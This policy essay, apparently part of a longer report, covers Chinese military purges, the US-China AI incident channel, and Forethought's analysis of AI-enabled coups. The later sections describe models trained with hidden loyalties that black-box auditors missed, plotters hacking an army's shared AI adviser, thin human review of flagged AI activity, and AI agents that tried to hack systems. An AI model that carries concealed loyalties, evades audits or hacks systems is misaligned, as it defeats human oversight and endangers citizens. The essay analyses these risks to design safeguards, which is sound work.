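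Outside experts disagree about why Zhang Youxia fell from power. *Making sense of Zhang Youxia's downfall* (Jerdén, Johansson and Ledberg, 2026) counted the explanations in 42 analyses. A power struggle appeared 29 times, corruption ten times and a disagreement over Taiwan policy seven times. These counts are weak evidence of the true cause, because the analysts mostly lack inside information. In the Taiwan explanation, Xi wanted the PLA ready for a possible operation by 2027, while Zhang thought 2035 more realistic. The Jamestown Foundation finds support for a dispute over military development in later *PLA Daily* articles.

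No public evidence links any of the removals to a dispute over AI. The published charges against Zhang and Liu do not mention such a dispute, and it is not among the explanations that Jerdén and colleagues counted.

The closest link is procurement, since Zhang and Li Shangfu both once ran the department that buys the PLA's weapons. A corrupt buyer might choose a bad AI product, but that would not be a dispute over who controls it.

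The charge of forming cliques resembles the definition of a faction used here, but the Party leadership decides which groups count as cliques. The purge served Xi's own position if he removed Zhang for becoming too powerful, and it served a public purpose if Zhang sold promotions. Both could be true, and outsiders cannot see the evidence needed to tell.

### Does hierarchy settle disputes or hide them?

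A single commander can decide quickly. Xi dissolved a force in a day, and nobody could appeal, while Anthropic and the Pentagon spent more than six months in two courts, which reached different results on two closely related decisions. The Commission also does well on several of the six tests of a working venue because it has authority over every unit, can see any secret and can issue binding orders. In a war, officers would at least know whose orders to follow.

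But top leaders can settle only the disputes that reach them. Saunders calls high-level attention the scarcest resource in government, and Xi cannot examine every quarrel over data or software. He has to rely on generals, commissars and inspectors, and the purges suggest that many of them failed him. Saunders thinks corruption among the monitors is probably why earlier efforts to tighten monitoring failed. In a speech that ABC Color quotes in Spanish, Xi complained that some of his directives "are not applied or are applied incorrectly".

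Fear makes this worse. If Zhang did tell Xi that the PLA would not be ready by 2027, other officers have now seen what may happen to someone who gives that advice. An officer who finds that the ship-finding model mistakes ferries for warships might have to accuse the general who approved it. With no outside body to tell, he could reasonably decide to say nothing.

The purges may exaggerate how often the hierarchy fails, because disputes that it settles well leave no public trace. Even so, equipment problems serious enough to get the Rocket Force's leaders removed had presumably existed for some time before anyone acted. The hierarchy seems to carry out decisions quickly but take a long time to notice that one is needed.

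Xi could bring in monitors from outside the PLA, such as the civilian security ministries. Saunders considers this possible but thinks Xi is more likely to promote younger generals and modestly strengthen the existing system. The outcome of the October meeting is consistent with that expectation. The meeting adopted a resolution on the Party's "self-governance", and its communiqué, *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (People's Daily, 2026), claims that the Party has already removed serious hidden dangers from the military.

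### The US-China channel for AI incidents

Four days after the Politburo expelled Zhang and Liu, Xi finished a summit with President Trump in Washington. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the White House announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November.

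Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the channel should let either government promptly warn the other of a serious incident. In remarks quoted in Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he added that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The governments were still developing the channel on 12 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). In September, the Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) noted that the White House had not given a starting date or said which incidents would count or what each side would have to disclose.

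Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* suggested what the channel might cover. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, thought an AI agent breaking into computer systems in the other country would be a likely reason to use it. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo said each government would first have to make its own companies report incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

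If an AI agent from a Chinese laboratory spread through an American hospital's network, Washington could use the channel to ask whether Beijing knew about it, and Beijing could reply that the laboratory had lost control and was trying to stop it. That exchange might prevent the United States from treating an accident as an attack. It would not give Washington the power to switch the agent off, nor would it establish who must pay for the damage. If Beijing denied that the agent was Chinese, the channel as announced has no investigator or judge to determine whether it was.

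Stopping a military system would be harder still. The Chinese official who answers the call may work for a civilian agency, and only the PLA's chain of command could order a military unit to stop its model. The official would have to reach the Central Military Commission, and perhaps Xi, before promising anything. Either government may also decline to answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

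The two countries have agreed on one principle about control, which Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed in November 2024: humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not specify which humans or create a way to verify compliance. Each country still decides for itself who may use or shut down a military AI system, and the incident channel does not change that.

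## Could a small group use AI to seize a state?

The leaders in the earlier cases needed other people to carry out their orders. A crew had to launch the drones over Pyongyang, and officials had to give DOGE access to the databases. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study for the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could end this dependence. They conclude that a small group or even one person could use AI to take over a country, including an established democracy.

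A takeover could be a military coup or an executive coup. In a military coup, officers seize power suddenly, by force or the threat of force. In an executive coup, a head of state gradually removes the checks on his power. In AXRP's *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), a podcast interview, Davidson gives Venezuela as an example of an executive coup. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but many observers considered it authoritarian by 2020.

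### The premises

| Premise | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| Taking and keeping power requires many people's cooperation | History |
| Some of those people refuse, and this restrains leaders | History |
| AI will become able to replace soldiers, officials and other workers | Forecast |
| Governments will replace many of them, including in the armed forces | Forecast, based mainly on military competition |
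| A few people could control the systems that take over | Forecast, with some early experiments |

If all five are true, a leader could do without the people who might have refused to help. Forethought does not assume AI will replace an entire army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units stayed out of the way, so AI might only have to replace those battalions.

"AI-Enabled Coups", published in April 2025, considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at strategy, hacking and weapons design, and that can also control robots able to replace soldiers. The paper acknowledged broad disagreement about whether and when such AI would exist, but said that many researchers and company leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years. Since then, AI models have taken over much of the programming at the companies that build them, but no army has replaced its infantry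 with robots.

### Open loyalty, hidden loyalty and exclusive access

Here, an AI system is loyal to someone if its developers have trained it to put that person's instructions or interests first. The loyalty can be open. Suppose a president buys robot infantry during a crisis with a rival power, arguing that robots should obey the commander-in-chief as soldiers do. The developer trains them to follow both the president and the law, without specifying which comes first. Months later, the president orders the robots to keep legislators out of parliament, and they obey.

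Davidson is not confident that current US law would forbid such an army. He thinks the framers of the Constitution clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military but wrote no rule for soldiers who cannot have a conscience.

The head of an AI company could also seize a state by giving its models a hidden loyalty to him. He tells the models that do the company's research to train the next model to favour him and to conceal this from testers. That model trains its successor in the same way. The company eventually sells one of the descendants to the army, and he can then command the army's robots.

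Some evidence suggests that AI models can be given simple forms of secret loyalty. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* describes an experiment in which Lamerton and Roger trained versions of Qwen-2.5, an openly available model, to favour a chosen party under specific conditions. Auditors who could only question the models failed to distinguish them from normal ones. In July 2025, users also found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's views before answering politically sensitive questions, which xAI said it had not intended. Neither example comes close to a model that decides for itself when to help the party it secretly serves, and researchers do not yet know whether current methods could produce one.

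The scenario also requires the company to let AI do most of its research with little human supervision. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase. The company's monitoring software flags about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. But staff still set the general direction of research and make the major decisions about training and releasing models. An executive who wanted to plant a loyalty in a model would therefore still have to recruit or deceive colleagues, though fewer of them now read the work closely enough to notice.

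A small group with exclusive access to powerful AI does not need loyal machines to seize a state. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of an army relies on the same AI system for strategic advice, and a few officers have much better hacking tools than anyone else. They hack the system and use it to tell every commander that the coup has already succeeded with broad military support. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a scenario in which a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to the company's next model and gradually use it for their own purposes.

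### What coups have needed

Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Davidson explains how they work using *Seizing Power* by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. On this account, soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to end up on the winning side, so the plotters' main task is to convince the whole military that they have already won.

Coup plotters capture radio stations and announce that the senior generals support them so that the rest of the army will believe the coup has wide support. Another tactic is to gather the top officers in a room and tell them that everyone present has agreed to the coup. If nobody objects, each officer concludes that the others support it. A tenth of an army can defeat a majority that prefers the government if the members of that majority don't know how many others share their preference.

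A government can survive a coup by the same logic. In Turkey in July 2016, plotters forced a presenter on state television to read their announcement. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan then appeared on a private channel by video call and urged people to go into the streets, and the coup collapsed within a day.

If Singh is right, the first premise should say that a coup needs active help from a few people and inaction from many. Robot soldiers would then be less essential than Forethought's most striking scenarios suggest, and control of the army's communications or its AI adviser would matter more. Robots would still make an important difference, because they would switch sides only if their training or operators made them. A human officer may switch when he believes that others have, or lose his nerve when the president appears on television.

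Governing a state takes much more cooperation than seizing it. Davidson cites a military regime in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it. To govern without that cooperation, a usurper would need AI that could run ministries, ports and power stations, and predicting such AI is a much bigger claim than predicting a few battalions of robots.

The premise about refusal is better supported, with South Korean soldiers' reluctance in December 2024 as a recent example. Military coups are very rare in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the constitution. Davidson is more worried about executive coups, and in 2025 he suggested Hungary as perhaps the best recent example of a leader removing checks on his power. Viktor Orbán then lost the April 2026 election, so voters can still remove a government even after a long erosion of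 checks.

Rulers who fear their own armies often divide them, a practice political scientists call counterbalancing. Saudi Arabia, for example, has a National Guard separate from its regular army. Erica De Bruin found in *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) that such rival forces make coups less likely to succeed. She also found that the army's resentment of them can provoke new attempts, and that fighting between the two can grow into civil war.

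AI could undo this division even if the forces keep separate commanders. If the army, the presidential guard and the police all use robots that run the same model, that model is a single point of failure. Someone who hacked it, or secretly built a loyalty into it, would not have to win over each force separately. Forethought makes a similar point about weapons that share software, and recommends that militaries buy from several independent developers.

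### Objections to the forecasts

Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, asked why other people would not use their own powerful AI to stop the plotters. Forethought accepts that a small group would struggle if everyone had similar systems. But it expects fewer people to have access to the most powerful systems, because training costs are rising, the first company to automate AI research could pull far ahead, and a government might merge the leading projects for security reasons. So far the Pentagon has models from several competing companies, which counts against the idea of a sole supplier. But a competitive market would not prevent a minister or chief executive from keeping the best version for their own use, since companies use their models internally for months before selling them.

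A usurper also has to trust his AI systems. A reader of *AI-enabled coups*, a version of the study on the forum LessWrong, objected that anyone who uses AI to seize power makes it very easy for AI with aims of its own to take that power from him. Davidson replied that a leader who wrongly believes the systems obey him could still complete the coup and lose control only later. Such a coup would harm citizens, but his reply does not explain why a careful leader would take the risk. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI agents have already tried to hack government websites and other companies' systems, and a general who knows this may prefer human soldiers.

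Banerjee (2026) argues in *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* that defenders have structural advantages against hidden loyalties but still have work to do. One likely advantage is that a developer controls its own training data, code and logs, while an intruder has to tamper with them without leaving a trace, though this advantage largely disappears if the culprit runs the company.

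Davidson puts the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10% and calls the number "very made up". He reaches it partly by imagining two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which would give 16% if the steps were independent. He then wonders whether the figure should be higher because there is more than one route to a coup. The estimate shows how seriously he takes the danger, but it is too rough to support much more than that.

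### Four safeguards, and who would rule on an order

The most direct safeguard is to divide control of military AI. Forethought suggests that each officer could command a small group of machines, so that a general would have to persuade many subordinates, or that large operations could require approval from several people. Davidson adds that one company's model could control a robot while another company's model could shut it down. Under these arrangements, the officers who must consent to an order would be the first to judge it. Forethought also mentions a possible judicial veto, but a court would have to sit at very short notice. Even in Anthropic's case, the court took weeks to decide on temporary relief. Shared control causes delay, and in a real invasion one absent or frightened official could block a lawful defence.

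Audits have to happen before anyone gives an order, because nobody can dispute an order they don't know about. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* describes a test in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model. Auditors who had the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) and its training data found the goal, but a team that could only question the model, as most outside auditors do, failed. Davidson suggests that companies should also deposit a copy of each model in a secure facility, where an executive could not destroy the evidence and investigators could examine the model years later with better methods.

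An auditor can report a suspicion, but a purchasing agency or regulator has to decide whether to reject the model. The supplier could challenge that decision in court, as Anthropic did. If the auditor were independent, the court could rely on the audit instead of the Pentagon's prediction that a model might hide a flaw. The auditors promised under the White House accord would provide weaker evidence because the companies hire them.

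Wide access to capable models would give a leader's opponents similar help with strategy and legal analysis. Forethought proposes sharing most such capabilities with the public. It would give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems and have several government bodies supervise weapons-design capabilities, because wider release could help terrorists or hostile states. Access could help legislators and judges understand quickly what the executive is doing, but it would not create a new venue for disputing an order, so they would still have to use their existing powers to stop it. If the executive withheld a model from the opposition, individual legislators might lack standing to sue for access.

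The remaining safeguard is to build systems that refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) calls for research into AI agents that obey human law. It defines agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as competently as human experts. Such an agent could do things that would be crimes if a person did them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that an agent obeys the law before giving it any public power, and that the agent should obey the law even when its user tells it not to.

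One legal obstacle to law-following AI is that the law imposes duties on people and organisations, and software is neither. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) identifies the central innovation of O'Keefe and colleagues' proposal as giving AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person, and examines whether this is legally sound and technically feasible. O'Keefe and colleagues describe their article as a first step that leaves many important questions open.

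With this safeguard, the model decides whether to follow a disputed order before any court does. A court might review a refusal later, but by then it would usually be too late to carry out the operation.

### Who writes the refusals?

Suppose the president's robots have had this training, and he again orders them to keep legislators out of parliament. He says armed rioters are inside and cites an emergency law. The speaker of parliament says the emergency expired at noon, and no court has ruled. The model has to choose between the two accounts within seconds, and every robot that runs it will probably make the same choice.

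Human soldiers ordered to help seize a state would react in different ways. Some would obey, some would stall and some would call a superior. No one designed their doubts or could change them overnight, but whoever sets an AI model's refusals can change them across the whole force with one update. Law-following AI can therefore restore the refusals that restrained earlier leaders, but far fewer people would decide what is refused.

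Even a rule that sounds cautious can help a usurper. A model trained to do nothing while the law is in dispute would neither attack parliament nor defend it. That could be enough for a coup to succeed, since a coup needs most forces only to stand aside. Davidson thinks a plotter who secretly controlled the loyalty of 10% of military AI could succeed if the other 90% defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis.

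A supplier that decides which orders its models refuse would have a stronger veto than the one the Pentagon saw in Anthropic's two refusals, because a commander could break a contract term and argue about it afterwards but could not make a robot move if its model refused the order. American suppliers have a legal reason to avoid this role. After the D.C. Circuit's ruling, a company that trained its models to reject military orders would risk exclusion unless the Pentagon had agreed.

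Leaving the task to the executive would let a president choose which of his own orders the AI systems refuse. An "all lawful uses" clause does not solve this, because it does not specify who decides what is lawful.

A legislature has a better claim, because it debates in public and opposition members can read the text. But a faction with a majority could write the rules in its own favour, and no statute can anticipate every emergency.

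Forethought considers leaving the interpretation to judges, by training systems to predict how a court would rule. It warns that a system that completely obeyed any committee would let that committee stage a coup. Soldiers today would probably ignore a supreme court that claimed all the powers of government, but a machine trained to defer to the court would obey it. The system could instead predict what the judges would say if they were acting in good faith, but its behavior would then depend heavily on the developer's idea of good faith. Forethought's strongest recommendation is to test models on a very wide range of unusual cases. Testing can show what a model will do in a disputed emergency, but the people who design the test must still agree on the right answer.

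Making AI too obedient to the law also has dangers. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of law-following AI might make too much permanent, and said that a country that automates its army will have decided in advance what the army does if California tries to secede. The problem is more immediate in an authoritarian state. A law-following police system in Moscow could have helped trace Nikolay Glukhin, because his protest was illegal under Russian law as the courts interpreted it.

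These dangers are smaller if the refusals are few and public. The legislature could limit them to clear attacks on the constitution, such as using force to stop parliament from meeting or to seize ballots. Several developers could implement the text separately, and changes could take effect only after a delay, so that nobody could rewrite it during a crisis. A refusal could also alert a designated court and the leaders of every party in parliament. Forethought has similarly suggested that systems should warn independent parties when someone asks for help with a coup.

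A military AI's refusal would help most if it withdrew only the AI and left human soldiers free to act. Forethought tentatively suggests that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that human troops should deal with any human uprising. Under that rule, the president could still send soldiers to parliament if rioters really were inside, but he would have to persuade them to go, and whoever wrote the AI's refusal rules could neither order them in nor hold them back. This works only while the state keeps enough soldiers, and military competition would push governments to have fewer of them.
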